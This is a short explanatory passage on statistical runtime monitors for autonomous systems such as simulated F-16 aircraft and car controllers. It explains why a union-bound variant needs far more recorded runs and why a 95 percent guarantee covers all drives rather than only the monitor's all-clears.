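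A second version of the method predicts a region for each future state and computes the lowest robustness possible within those regions. This shows which part of the formula is at risk, but the method has to divide the failure probability among all future steps. With 200 steps and a total failure probability of 5 percent, each step gets 0.025 percent, which requires at least 3,999 recordings instead of 19. Lindemann and colleagues had 5,680 recordings for a simulated F-16 aircraft but only 200 for each car controller, so they used only the first version for the cars.

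The 95 percent refers to all drives, not just those in which the monitor gives the all-clear. Suppose it gives the all-clear in 10 percent of drives and is wrong in half of those. It is then wrong in only 5 percent of all drives, which the guarantee allows. Before relying on such a monitor to decide when to intervene, an engineer should also measure how often its all-clears are wrong.
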